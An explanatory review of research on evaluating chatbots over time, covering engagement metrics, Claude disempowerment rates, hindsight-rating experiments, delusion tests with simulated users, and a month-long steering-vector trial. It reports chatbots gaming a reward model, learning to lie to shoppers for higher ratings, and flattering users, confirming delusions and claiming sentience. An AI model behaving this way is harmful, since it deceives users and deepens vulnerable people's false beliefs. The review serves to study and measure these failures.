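The tests mainly measured engagement breadth and engagement depth. Breadth is the share of periods within the week in which a user was active, averaged over all users. Depth is the average amount of use among people who used the product at all. If the periods are days, Marta, who talks to her chatbot every evening, has a breadth of 1, while someone who solves a problem on Monday and needs no more help has a breadth of 1/7. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised engagement, by up to 8.8%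 for breadth and 19.4% for depth.

Version 12, the exception, shows that a week of use can reveal problems that ratings of single replies miss. Nie and colleagues trained their chatbots with a reward model, a program that predicts which of two replies people would prefer. On messages from real users, version 12's replies scored higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. But when people used version 12 for a week, depth fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed. The researchers concluded that training had exploited weaknesses in the reward model, and they now treat any win rate above 65% as a warning.

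The longer test therefore corrected the shorter one, but only on whether people would use the product more. The researchers checked safety separately, and neither engagement measure would show whether users had become lonelier or more dependent. Across the 15 versions, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%, and the share that sounded preachy fell from about 25% to under 18%. Those changes could mean that replies became more polite or less likely to disagree with users, and either could accompany higher engagement.

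### Classifying 1.5 million Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined how conversations with Claude might affect users, rather than whether users liked them. The team, led from Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. It defined a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

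A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values or does afterwards, so the researchers mainly rated the potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. The table combines their definitions with the approximate rates in Anthropic's summary of the research.

| What the conversation could distort | Moderate potential | Severe potential |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude validates a questionable belief or gives biased information (1 in 245) | Claude confirms a delusion or supplies invented information (1 in 1,300, or 0.076%) |
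| Value judgements | The user regularly relies on Claude to say what is right or wrong (1 in 210) | The user systematically hands over moral judgement (1 in 2,100) |
| Actions | The user delegates some significant decisions (1 in 113) | The user delegates many decisions in several areas of life (1 in 6,000) |

These rates are low, but if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000. The risk also depends heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. The scale is meant to identify conversations like Marta's session about her sister's wedding.

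Sharma and colleagues used one Claude model to screen out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and a stronger one to classify the rest. In a check against human labels, the screening kept almost 90% of the conversations with moderate or severe ratings. More than 95% of the stronger model's ratings fell within one level of the human rating. This is a weak test, because on a four-level scale a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". Sharma and colleagues say that their rates are not precise estimates.

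Reading whole conversations mattered most for distorted beliefs. Most of these cases escalated as users brought suspicions or grand ideas about themselves, Claude confirmed them, and the users built on the confirmation. An early excerpt would have made many of these conversations look safer than they were. Distorted value judgements and actions more often stayed at a similar level throughout, so an excerpt could represent them better. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time.

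### How users rated those conversations

Sharma and colleagues applied the same classification to 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs up. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion had a higher thumbs-up rate than this for all three kinds of distortion.

The researchers then looked for "actualised" distortion, meaning evidence in a conversation that the potential distortion had actually happened. For actions, a user might report sending a message that Claude had drafted and regretting it. For beliefs, a user might say that Claude had opened their eyes to something that was in fact false. Such evidence was rare in the December sample, appearing in 0.018% of conversations for actions and 0.048% for beliefs. The researchers found none for value judgements.

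Rated conversations with actualised distortion of actions or value judgements received substantially fewer thumbs up than the baseline, but those with actualised distortion of beliefs still received more.

This pattern fits the idea that people mark a conversation down only once they have seen its result. Suppose Marta gives her chatbot a thumbs up on Tuesday, after it helps her write to her sister. On Thursday her sister replies, hurt, and Marta goes back to the conversation, writes that the message didn't sound like her, and gives a thumbs down. Someone who believes in a conspiracy may never get such a clear correction, and may take each new event as further proof. Most users with actualised false beliefs expressed continued belief rather than regret.

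However, the definitions would have produced some of this difference even if seeing the result had no effect on ratings. To count as actualised distortion of actions or value judgements, a conversation had to show that the user regretted or disowned what had happened because of Claude's influence. People who have just written "you made me do stupid things" are unlikely to give a thumbs up. For beliefs, regret was only one of several kinds of evidence. Another was a statement that Claude had convinced the user, which often comes with gratitude.

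The definitions also leave out people who regret a message but never tell the chatbot. If Marta does this, her conversation counts only as potential distortion and keeps Tuesday's thumbs up. If many users do the same, the high ratings for potentially harmful conversations include some from people who later changed their minds. The researchers examined conversations separately rather than following users over time, so they also couldn't see whether Marta returned in a new conversation. They suggest that their figures for actualised harm are probably too low.

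Thumbs ratings have other weaknesses as evidence. Users volunteer them, perhaps most often when a conversation has gone unusually well or badly. Users rate a single reply, but the researchers classified the conversation leading up to it, so a thumbs up might be for a helpful paragraph in an otherwise harmful session. Users also did not see an alternative reply, so someone who approved of Claude's verdict that their partner was "toxic" might have approved even more of a reply that helped them think it through.

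Timing could explain part of the high ratings. The share of thumbs up rose from about 76% in October 2024 to 84% a year later. Conversations with moderate or severe potential became more common over the same period, so a disproportionate share of them came from months when users rated everything more favourably. The average from June 2025 onwards was about 83%, so timing alone could put these conversations up to three percentage points above the overall baseline. The researchers found the same pattern across all subjects, so a shift in topics is an unlikely explanation, but they do not report a comparison of conversations from the same month.

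The same problem weakens another result. In several personal subjects, months with more conversations also had higher rates of distortion potential, with a correlation of 0.92 for mental health. But two quantities that both rise over about 14 months will be strongly correlated whether or not users prefer the riskier conversations.

### From approval to training

High ratings for risky conversations matter more if they affect how developers train the next model. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested a preference model, which scores replies during training in place of a person. They created 360 conversations likely to elicit a disempowering answer and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each. They then took the reply that the preference model scored highest from larger and larger selections. If the model tended to score disempowering replies higher, their share among the winners should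 have grown with the size of the selection.

The share did not change substantially. Anthropic had trained this preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, so its scores did not simply reproduce users' thumbs ratings. The result is consistent with OpenAI's explanation that its main reward signal had restrained sycophancy until other signals weakened its influence. But the preference model did not reliably steer Claude away from disempowering replies. The automatic grader also sometimes labelled replies inconsistently for no apparent reason, which could have hidden a modest preference in either direction.

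Removing users' ratings from training would not necessarily prevent sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines training in which an AI scores replies against written criteria. When the criteria described supportiveness or courtesy as validation, deference and avoidance of conflict, this training could make a model more sycophantic. The paper does not claim that all AI feedback has this effect, and careful criteria could presumably reward a supportive reply that also disagrees with the user.

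### Rating again after learning the outcome

The Claude data can't show what would happen if every user learned the outcome, because users learned it by chance and only some returned to report it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment that controlled whether users learned the outcome. They argue that a rating given at the end of a conversation depends on what the user expects to happen next, and that a chatbot can raise the rating by making the user too optimistic.

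In simplified form, let s be a possible state of the world and U(s) the benefit to the user if s is true. The immediate rating then reflects

V(now) = Σ b(s) U(s),

where b(s) is the probability that the user assigns to s after the conversation. A rating given in hindsight reflects

V(later) = Σ p(s) U(s),

where p(s) comes from a source that the chatbot's reply cannot influence, such as the product that arrives in the post.

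Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and the one on offer doesn't have it. Buying a television with 8K is worth 1 to the customer, buying one without it is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the chatbot falsely says that the television has 8K and the customer is 90% convinced, the customer expects a value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from buying it, but the actual value is −1. If the chatbot is honest, the customer buys nothing and gets 0. If customers' ratings follow the benefit they expect, training on immediate ratings rewards lying.

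Liang and colleagues first tested this with a language model playing the customers. When they trained a chatbot on ratings given straight after the conversation, customers' satisfaction rose while the real benefit fell, eventually below zero. When the simulated customers learned the outcome before rating, satisfaction and real benefit both rose. The researchers call this second method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

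They then had 200 people try two small chatbots, one trained by each method. Each participant had a shopping requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could learn about the products only by asking the chatbot. Participants decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, while people who had bought nothing learned nothing new. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

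| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The real benefit was −1 for a product that failed the requirement and 0 for no purchase. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the maximum was 1.

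The two chatbots' average first ratings differed by only 0.05 points, while individual ratings had a standard deviation of about one point. After participants learned the outcome, the gap was more than a point. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, the first rating had no significant correlation with the real benefit, so even an average of thousands of such ratings would have been a poor guide to whether customers got what they needed.

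Participants gave both ratings in the same experiment, and they changed their verdict because of new information, not months of use. A short test can therefore detect this kind of harm if the evaluator knows the outcome and can reveal it. A longer study that repeatedly measures satisfaction could miss a false belief for as long as participants hold it.

The shopping task made hindsight unusually easy. Whether a television has 8K resolution is a matter of fact, and the researchers had deliberately hidden the specifications that a real customer could look up. They also assigned the requirements, so nobody had to work out what they wanted. Marta can't check her decision about her sister's wedding in the same way. An angry reply from her sister would tell her more than she knew on Tuesday, but it wouldn't establish that refusing was a mistake. People may also blame a chatbot for sound advice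 that turned out badly, or praise poor advice after a lucky result.

Liang and colleagues train on simulated outcomes because developers can't let thousands of people make bad decisions just to collect their ratings. They argue that even an inaccurate simulation removes the reward for deception, as long as the chatbot's reply can't influence the simulation. But an inaccurate simulation could still reward bad advice, and they acknowledge that complicated decisions may need something more elaborate. Training on hindsight ratings also helped only slightly on a separate test of sycophancy, where lower scores are better. The original model scored 0.685, the version trained on immediate ratings 0.700 and the version trained on hindsight 0.667.

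A developer could collect real hindsight by asking users a week later whether they followed the advice and how it turned out. This would reach some people who never reopen the conversation, though those who have stopped using the chatbot might not answer. Even if everyone answered, the developer would not know how the same people would have fared with a less agreeable chatbot, which is why researchers have also run randomised trials of sycophantic advice.

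## Long test conversations with simulated users

Some conversations are too dangerous to try on a real person, so evaluators often use a simulated user. To test for the problem in Marta's session, they would write a persona describing someone in her position. They would then write the persona's messages in advance or instruct a language model to improvise them. The conversation would run for a fixed number of turns, and people or an LLM judge would score each reply or the whole session.

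A script gives every chatbot the same messages. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) uses scripted scenarios of 12 turns, in which the user voices early delusional ideas around turns 4 to 6 and holds them more firmly by turns 7 to 9. But a scripted user can't react to the chatbot's replies. Even if a reply would have persuaded Marta to phone her sister, her next scripted message would still complain about the forgotten birthday. A model playing Marta could report how the call went, but then each chatbot would have a different conversation, and some of the difference in scores might come from Marta's messages.

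### One model, two interfaces

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations about delusional and conspiratorial ideas. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-5, each through the ChatGPT website and through the API, which lets a program query a model directly. They used the same 14 opening messages for each of the four combinations. In one message, the user has slept for two hours and believes that the lifts are stopping at the floors they think of.

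Kimi K2, another language model, played the user. Its instructions described a trusting "seeker" who lets the chatbot lead them into delusional thinking but doesn't start it, and who never ends the conversation. ChatGPT replied 20 times in each conversation. On the website, research assistants had to copy every message by hand, which helps explain why most evaluators use the developer interface.

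Two research assistants graded each reply for four harmful and four helpful behaviours. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3, and one reply could contain several instances. The table shows the average total strength per reply.

| Behaviour | GPT-4o, developer interface | GPT-4o, website | GPT-5, developer interface | GPT-5, website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
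| Reinforcing a delusion | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| All helpful behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Referring the user to help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

GPT-5 behaved less harmfully than GPT-4o in both interfaces, with harmful behaviour falling by 85% in the developer interface and by 69% on the website. GPT-4o hardly ever referred the user to outside help through the developer interface, though it often did so on the website. OpenAI describes the developer versions as the models used in ChatGPT, so the differences between interfaces may come from the system prompt, safety filters or further training. GPT-5 did slightly worse on the website than in the developer interface, but with 14 conversations per combination this could be chance.

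GPT-5 averages at most 0.78 sycophantic behaviours per reply, and probably fewer, because the 0.78 in the table is a total strength in which a strong instance counts as three points. Kirgis and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the rate when they write that GPT-5 still averages nearly one per reply.

The results also changed over time. An earlier version of the test, SpiralBench, used the same openings in mid-August 2025. GPT-5 then showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour through the developer interface, but in early October the ratio was roughly reversed. GPT-4o's scores hardly changed, so a difference in test procedure is unlikely to explain the shift. OpenAI had probably updated GPT-5 without changing its name.

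### Why an average can hide a rise

On the website, GPT-4o and GPT-5 had almost the same average for referring the user to help, 0.81 and 0.85. But GPT-4o's referrals peaked at the fourth reply and then declined, while GPT-5's started low and peaked near the end. One research assistant noted that GPT-4o recommended professional help early in a conversation, then began to escalate rapidly after about the seventh turn. Referrals that come only at the beginning are badly timed if the user's ideas are becoming more extreme.

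The average loses this information. Suppose, for example, that a judge scores eight replies from each of three chatbots for agreement with a delusion, from 0 (none) to 3 (strong).

| Chatbot | Scores in order | Average | First four | Last four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| B | 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 1, 2, 2, 1, 1, 2, 2, 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

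Chatbot A is joining in the delusion while B is backing out of it. An excerpt from the start would favour A, and one from the end would favour B. A test that graded only the last reply would give B full marks even though B had strongly confirmed the delusion twice.

In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a proposal in JMIR Mental Health, Morrin (2026) asks evaluators to report the whole series. They would record when a warning sign first appears, whether the chatbot corrects itself when challenged, and how long a safety intervention lasts. Morrin also suggests counting the turns before the first high-risk cue. If a score of 2 counts as high risk, A reaches that level at its fifth reply, B at its first and C at its second.

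Many multi-turn tests stop at about five turns, but harmful conversations can run to hundreds of exchanges. Morrin therefore wants evaluators to check these short tests against much longer conversations, while keeping single-reply checks for acute hazards, where one bad answer is enough to do harm.

Reporting scores for every turn requires more reliable grading than reporting an average, in which random errors partly cancel out. For single replies, the scores of Kirgis and colleagues' two research assistants correlated at 0.41 across all behaviours, 0.68 for referrals to help and only 0.09 for harmful advice. The finding about the timing of referrals therefore concerns the behaviour the graders agreed on most, although each curve averages only 14 conversations. The graders agreed too little on harmful advice for a similar curve to mean much.

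### From 20 turns to 40

*MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on mental-health support. Claude Haiku 4.5 played 50 patients, each with a detailed life story, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored each session as a whole from 1 to 6 on five criteria, including clinical accuracy, professional conduct and how well the chatbot communicated. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 3.83. When the researchers extended the sessions from 20 to 40 turns, scores fell considerably on every criterion.

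These numbers count messages from both speakers, so a 40-turn session contains 20 chatbot replies. A conversation that Kirgis and colleagues describe as having 20 turns also contains 20 chatbot replies. Readers therefore need to know whose messages are counted before comparing published turn counts.

The lower scores don't prove that the later replies were worse. A longer session gives the judge more chances to find a serious fault, so the session's score can fall even if the quality of the replies stays the same. Separate scores for early and late replies would help distinguish this effect from a decline in quality. The simulated patients may also have become harder to help, or less realistic, as the sessions went on.

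### Whether the conversation history is to blame

Researchers can test how earlier conversation affects a chatbot's reply by keeping the latest message the same and changing only what came before it. In *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026), a researcher played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn user, in a long conversation with GPT-5. By the end, Lee believed that reality was a simulation he could edit, and the chatbot had adopted a name and claimed to be conscious.

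The researchers then gave five models the same test messages with none of this conversation as context, with its first 50 turns or with all 116. The messages included requests for support in stopping psychiatric medication and in hiding beliefs from a clinician. The researchers presented the earlier chatbot replies to each model as its own. Human raters scored each reply to the test messages from 0 to 3 for risky and protective behaviour, without knowing which model had written it.

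| Model | Average risk | Average safety | Effect of more history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | No significant change |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Risk rose |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | Risk rose and safety fell |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safety rose |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Safety rose and risk fell slightly |

GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no conversation history to 1.50 with half of it and 2.12 with all of it. A single-message test would therefore have made GPT-4o look much safer than it was later in the conversation. The same test would have revealed Grok's risk, since Grok scored 1.65 with no history. It would have missed the improvement in Claude and GPT-5.2, which intervened more firmly when they had more of Lee's story and often took responsibility for the earlier replies before changing course.

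A delusional history therefore doesn't by itself make every model's replies more delusional. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of length, because Lee's messages became more extreme as the conversation grew longer. A comparison with 116 turns of harmless conversation would have separated the effect of length from that of content. Each model answered most messages only once, though the answers were largely consistent in the two cases that Nicholls and colleagues repeated.

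Real conversations gave a less encouraging result for a similar model. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed 589 stretches of chat from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. After each user message, a newer model wrote the next reply based on the real conversation up to that point, and an LLM judge scored it. The test then returned to the original conversation. The main test used stretches of up to 20 messages. When the researchers put 350 more messages in front of these, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

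GPT-5.4 produced more delusional replies and discouraged violence less often when the conversation history was longer. In an analysis that allowed for the chatbot's earlier behaviour, each additional 100 messages still raised the rate of delusional replies by about four percentage points and the rate of replies expressing a personal bond by about six. Sycophancy showed no clear change.

GPT-5.2 became safer when given more of Lee's history, while GPT-5.4 became less safe when given more of the real users' histories. The models and test messages differed, so the studies don't directly contradict each other. The results may differ because Lee's story builds steadily towards an obvious crisis, whereas real users mix alarming messages with ordinary talk. If so, a well-constructed simulation may make the danger easier to recognise than it is in real conversations.

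### Comparing the simulations with real chat logs

*DelusionEval* takes its conversations from chat logs that Moore and colleagues had collected from 19 users. The logs contain 4,761 conversations, or about 250 per user. Half of these had no more than 14 messages, but the average was 82 because some were extremely long. A test with 20 chatbot replies is therefore longer than most of the conversations. But it leaves out the few very long sessions, such as those in the Brooks transcript, and the user's return the next day.

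The content of the simulations only partly matches that of the logs. Flattery was common in both, and about half the real users discussed the kind of pseudoscientific theories that a simulated seeker might pursue. But all 19 real users also treated the chatbot as sentient and expressed friendship or romantic interest, and 21.2% of the chatbot's messages misrepresented it as sentient. Kirgis and colleagues did not grade claims of consciousness, although SpiralBench had included them. Ten of their 14 openings concerned mania, psychosis or conspiracies.

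This omission matters because attachment seems to develop through the exchange. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it within the next three messages. Conversations also lasted more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest. The logs can't show whether the romance prolonged the conversations or whether the most involved users both talked longer and expressed more romantic interest. A simulated user can't help answer that question if it must keep talking for exactly 20 exchanges.

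Most of the logged conversations were with GPT-4o, and all the users had reported harm. The logs therefore show what a simulated delusional spiral should contain, but not how often an ordinary conversation turns into a real one.

Replaying the logs doesn't fully reproduce what happened. In the selected stretches, 86% of the original replies were delusional by the judge's criteria, compared with 50% when GPT-4o answered the same messages again. Some improvement was inevitable, because the researchers had picked stretches in which the chatbot behaved badly. The original chatbot may also have had a different system prompt or memories from other conversations. Kirgis and colleagues found a difference in the opposite direction, with GPT-4o behaving worse in the developer interface than on the website. An evaluator therefore can't correct for the parts of the real product that a test leaves out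 by assuming that the test always errs in one direction.

### How realistic simulated users are

The main objection to these tests, raised by Mitchell and colleagues, is that simulated users become implausible over time. In one of Kirgis and colleagues' conversations, the simulated user took GPT-5's advice and reported calling a crisis line. The user then described riding in an ambulance and arriving at the hospital, apparently chatting throughout, and GPT-5 responded positively. Kimi K2, which played the user, had been instructed to avoid pretending to do things in real life. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they had not calibrated their simulated user against real conversations.

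Pombal and colleagues compared their simulated patients with people. Ten psychologists each posed as patients in 25-minute conversations with a chatbot. The researchers took 432 messages from these conversations and had GPT-5 write messages as the same patients, using the full MindEval instructions and three simpler versions. They then represented the content and style of all the messages numerically. The messages written with the full instructions were closest to the psychologists' on average. Without directions about style, the model wrote almost ten times as much as a person.

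This is useful evidence about individual messages, but it doesn't rule out drift. A model could write messages that are each plausible and still produce an implausible patient over 40 turns. The comparison also used psychologists acting as patients, who may have behaved differently from people seeking help.

The same researchers' experts found the simulated patients too easy to work with. The patients quickly disclosed personal matters and accepted suggestions, and some became caricatures, such as a 60-year-old lawyer troubled by an old case who sounded excessively ominous. Stricter instructions made the patients too alike. A chatbot that gives poor advice may look better if the patient never resists it. In a test about delusions, however, a user who accepts everything may make the chatbot look more dangerous.

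Unrealistic simulated users may distort chatbots' scores more than their ranking. When Pombal and colleagues replaced Claude with GPT-5 as the patient, 86% of the pairwise rankings between chatbots stayed the same. This shows that the ranking doesn't depend on one particular simulator, but human patients might still produce a different one, because both simulators may be too agreeable. Scores can change greatly with the persona, as Gong and colleagues found when most chatbots suddenly succeeded with a second set of simulated users.

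*Lost in Delusion* (2026) compares simulated users who are distressed and delusional with otherwise similar users who are only distressed. When open-source models validated what the user had said, 73–81% of those replies were unsafe if the user was delusional, compared with 28–38% if the user was only distressed. An oddity in the simulated user that affects both versions equally can't explain that gap. The test also showed clear differences between chatbots, with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirming delusions in fewer than 5% of turns and Llama-3.3-70B in 41%.

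Developers can also test a remedy on simulated users before exposing real people to it. In *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues ran 12-turn conversations with nine simulated personas under three conditions. Periodic interventions to ground the conversation lowered the score for confirming unsupported beliefs by 0.55 points, on a scale from −1 to 4, compared with no intervention. A single safety instruction worked about as well. Because the study used nine artificial personas and automated judges, its results are a reason to test the remedy further, and Liu and colleagues don't present them as evidence that patients would benefit.

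### Developers' own tests

OpenAI published a 40-turn test of conversations about suicide and self-harm in October 2025. According to Morrin, the share of desirable replies from the August version of GPT-5 fell as the number of earlier messages rose, while the October version was more stable. A single pass rate would not have shown how performance changed during the conversation.

In Anthropic's multi-turn test on the same subject, reported in December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 78% and the older Opus 4.1 in 56%. Morrin infers that these conversations had 15 turns. The overall rates show clear progress between models, but not whether the remaining failures came early or late in the conversations. Anthropic also tests whether its models can change course when given real conversations that have already gone wrong.

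Anthropic reports results for single requests and longer conversations separately in its 2026 system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but it did about as well as Mythos 5 over several turns. Claude Opus 5 behaved much like Opus 4.8 in the multi-turn tests, although Anthropic found its answers longer and more detailed than desirable in some conversations aimed at reducing harm. In a new multi-turn test about elections, Opus 5 produced fewer failed and borderline responses than Opus 4.8.

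The cards also support Kirgis and colleagues' point about interfaces. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some respects at handling discussions of suicide and self-harm, and Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on its website, claude.ai. People who use the same models through another company's app may not get those instructions. A report of a safety result is therefore incomplete unless it states which system prompt the model had.

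### What a transcript cannot show

Even a perfectly realistic conversation would not show whether the chatbot had harmed anyone. Morrin warns that people in very different mental states can write similar messages. A patient whose thoughts are hard to follow may pose no risk to anyone, while some of the patients at highest risk say the least. A judge that reads only the text may therefore flag the wrong person.

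The chatbot's replies are also difficult to judge. On day 3 of the 30-day script that Sterna and colleagues used, Claude Haiku 4.5 first advised the user to step away from the chatbot, and it gave that advice on 28 days in all. Two versions of GPT-5.1 eventually described the user's condition in stable clinical terms, but they never gave that advice and continued to offer reassurance and company. The difference in behaviour is clear, since two coders agreed on 95% of the replies they both checked for such advice.

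It is much less clear which behaviour would have served the user better. Sterna and colleagues criticise Haiku for disengaging too early and GPT-5.1 for failing to disengage. Morrin points out that people who leave psychotherapy prematurely tend to do worse, and that a broken connection to a crisis line can interrupt someone's recovery. These comparisons make it unsafe to assume that ending the conversation is harmless, but they don't prove that a chatbot should keep talking, since a therapist or crisis worker can do things that a chatbot can't.

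Morrin therefore proposes asking people after a conversation how certain they are of their beliefs, whether they would consider contrary evidence, how agitated they feel and how strongly they want to continue. Researchers would also track participants' sleep and behaviour and, with consent, link donated transcripts to health records. A language model playing Marta could fill in the same questionnaire, but it would be answering in character.

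## Four weeks with a chatbot that seeks a relationship

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied for a month whether real people wanted to keep talking to a chatbot. The researchers, most of them at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, varied how hard the chatbot tried to befriend its users. They repeatedly asked the users how much they liked it and how they felt about the conversations ending.

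In this study, a relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, shows emotion, claims experiences of its own, gradually tells the user more about itself and signals that it cares about the relationship. A relationship-avoiding chatbot is formal and impersonal. If Marta mentioned her forgotten birthday, the relationship-seeking chatbot might reply that it knows how that feels, while the other might list ways to raise the subject with her sister.

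### Setting the strength with a steering vector

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations to push the model towards a certain kind of behaviour. Kirk and colleagues added theirs at layer 31 of Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model from Meta:

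steered activations = original activations + λv

Here v is the steering vector and λ sets its strength. The trials used λ values of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The model is warmest at 1 and unchanged at 0. At −1 the researchers subtract the whole vector, which makes the model cold and formal.

The researchers found v using 15,896 training examples, each with a relationship-seeking ("warm") and a relationship-avoiding ("cool") reply to the same prompt. Let W be the natural logarithm of the factor by which adding or subtracting v changes the probability of the warm reply, and let C be the same for the cool reply. Training adjusts v to make W − C large when v is added and strongly negative when it is subtracted. For example, if adding v doubles the probability of the warm reply and halves that of the cool one, W − C is ln 2 − ln 0.5, or about 1.39.

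A written instruction can also make a chatbot warmer, but a user may undo it by asking for a different style. In simulated conversations where users asked for less warmth, instructed models became 3.9 to 4.5 points less relationship-seeking on a ten-point scale. Steered models moved by less than 0.25 points when users asked for more or less warmth, but the researchers ran that test at λ = ±1.5, which is stronger than any level in the trials. The unsteered model changed almost as much as the instructed ones, so the main comparisons exclude zero and compare the two positive levels with the two negative ones.

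In a preliminary study, 297 people found the chatbot steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, while its replies stayed coherent. But the vector also raised the model's score on a test of sycophancy, from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. The trials therefore can't separate the effect of a friendly manner from the effect of being agreed with more often.

### A month of conversations and a single conversation

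Kirk and colleagues ran two trials between April and June 2025, both with UK adults recruited through the paid research platform Prolific.

| | Repeated exposure | Single exposure |
|---|---|---|
| People at the start | 2,028 | 1,506 |
| Contact with the chatbot | 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks | One session of 30–40 minutes, including questionnaires |
| Final questionnaire | On the last day | About a month later, with no further sessions |
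| People who completed it | 1,820 | 1,303 |

Within each trial, the researchers randomly assigned each person a level of λ, a subject and a chatbot with or without memory. Some people chose from 25 emotional and personal topics, such as health, careers and relationships. The others chose from 25 UK policy questions, on which the chatbot was instructed to argue in favour. In the memory condition, the chatbot received GPT-4o's summaries of the person's earlier conversations. The four-week trial had about 100 people in each of the 20 combinations.

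The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two trials, so a difference between the trials may come from the extra conversations or from whatever led some people to sign up for a month of daily sessions. Both groups came from the same pool, so large differences between them are less likely.

### From an 11-point lead to a 4-point lead

After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100 on how engaging, likeable and helpful it was. The relationship-seeking models scored 11 points higher for engagement than the relationship-avoiding ones in the first session, but 4 points higher by the twentieth.

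The reported trends account for this. Ratings of the relationship-seeking models fell by 0.17 points per session while those of the relationship-avoiding models rose by 0.19, so the gap narrowed by 0.36 points per session. Over the 19 steps from the first session to the twentieth, it narrowed by 6.8 points, leaving the relationship-seeking models about 4.2 points ahead. At the same rate, the two kinds of chatbot would have been rated equally after another 12 sessions, but nobody observed those sessions, and the trend may have levelled off.

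Slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people warming to the reserved chatbots, so habituation, the fading of a response with repetition, explains only part of it. Ratings of the relationship-seeking chatbots fell only slightly. On the average trend, someone who gave one 70 points on the first day would have given it about 67 on the last. Marta would hardly notice such a change in herself, and detecting it takes a large trial.

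The size of the lead is less certain than its direction. Kirk and colleagues report an average lead of 5.4 points for engagement over the month, but a steady decline from 11 to 4 would average 7.5. The two estimates are probably based on different weightings of the data.

The average helpfulness ratings of the two kinds of chatbot differed by only 0.2 points, which was not significant. This comparison stayed stable over the month, so one session would have been enough to compare their helpfulness.

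The choice of subject produced a clearer reversal. Emotional conversations began 2.7 points ahead of political ones in engagement, but the lead shrank by 0.22 points per session. At that rate, it would have disappeared by about the fourteenth session, and political conversations would have finished 1.5 points ahead. An evaluator who stopped after one day would have concluded that people preferred emotional conversations. Over the whole month, engagement did not differ significantly, though people found the emotional conversations 4.3 points less helpful.

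Users rated the chatbot most appealing at moderate warmth, around λ = 0.5, and less appealing at full strength. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel when a robot looks almost human, and suggest that extravagant emotion or invented life experiences put users off.

### Liking a chatbot and wanting it

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek or continue it. The two usually go together, but someone can keep checking a phone without enjoying it. Kirk and colleagues asked about attachment every Friday to find out whether wanting and liking can also separate with chatbots.

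The researchers measured wanting mainly through separation distress, or how much participants agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." They also measured perceived understanding, which combined how much participants felt connected to the chatbot, felt understood by it and felt that it was aware of their thoughts.

| Measure, from 0 to 100 | Average lead of relationship-seeking models | Weekly change across all groups | Extra weekly change for each 1-point rise in λ |
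|---|---|---|---|
| Separation distress | +6.0 | +1.9 | +0.6 |
| Perceived understanding | +10.3 | −1.7 | −0.5 |

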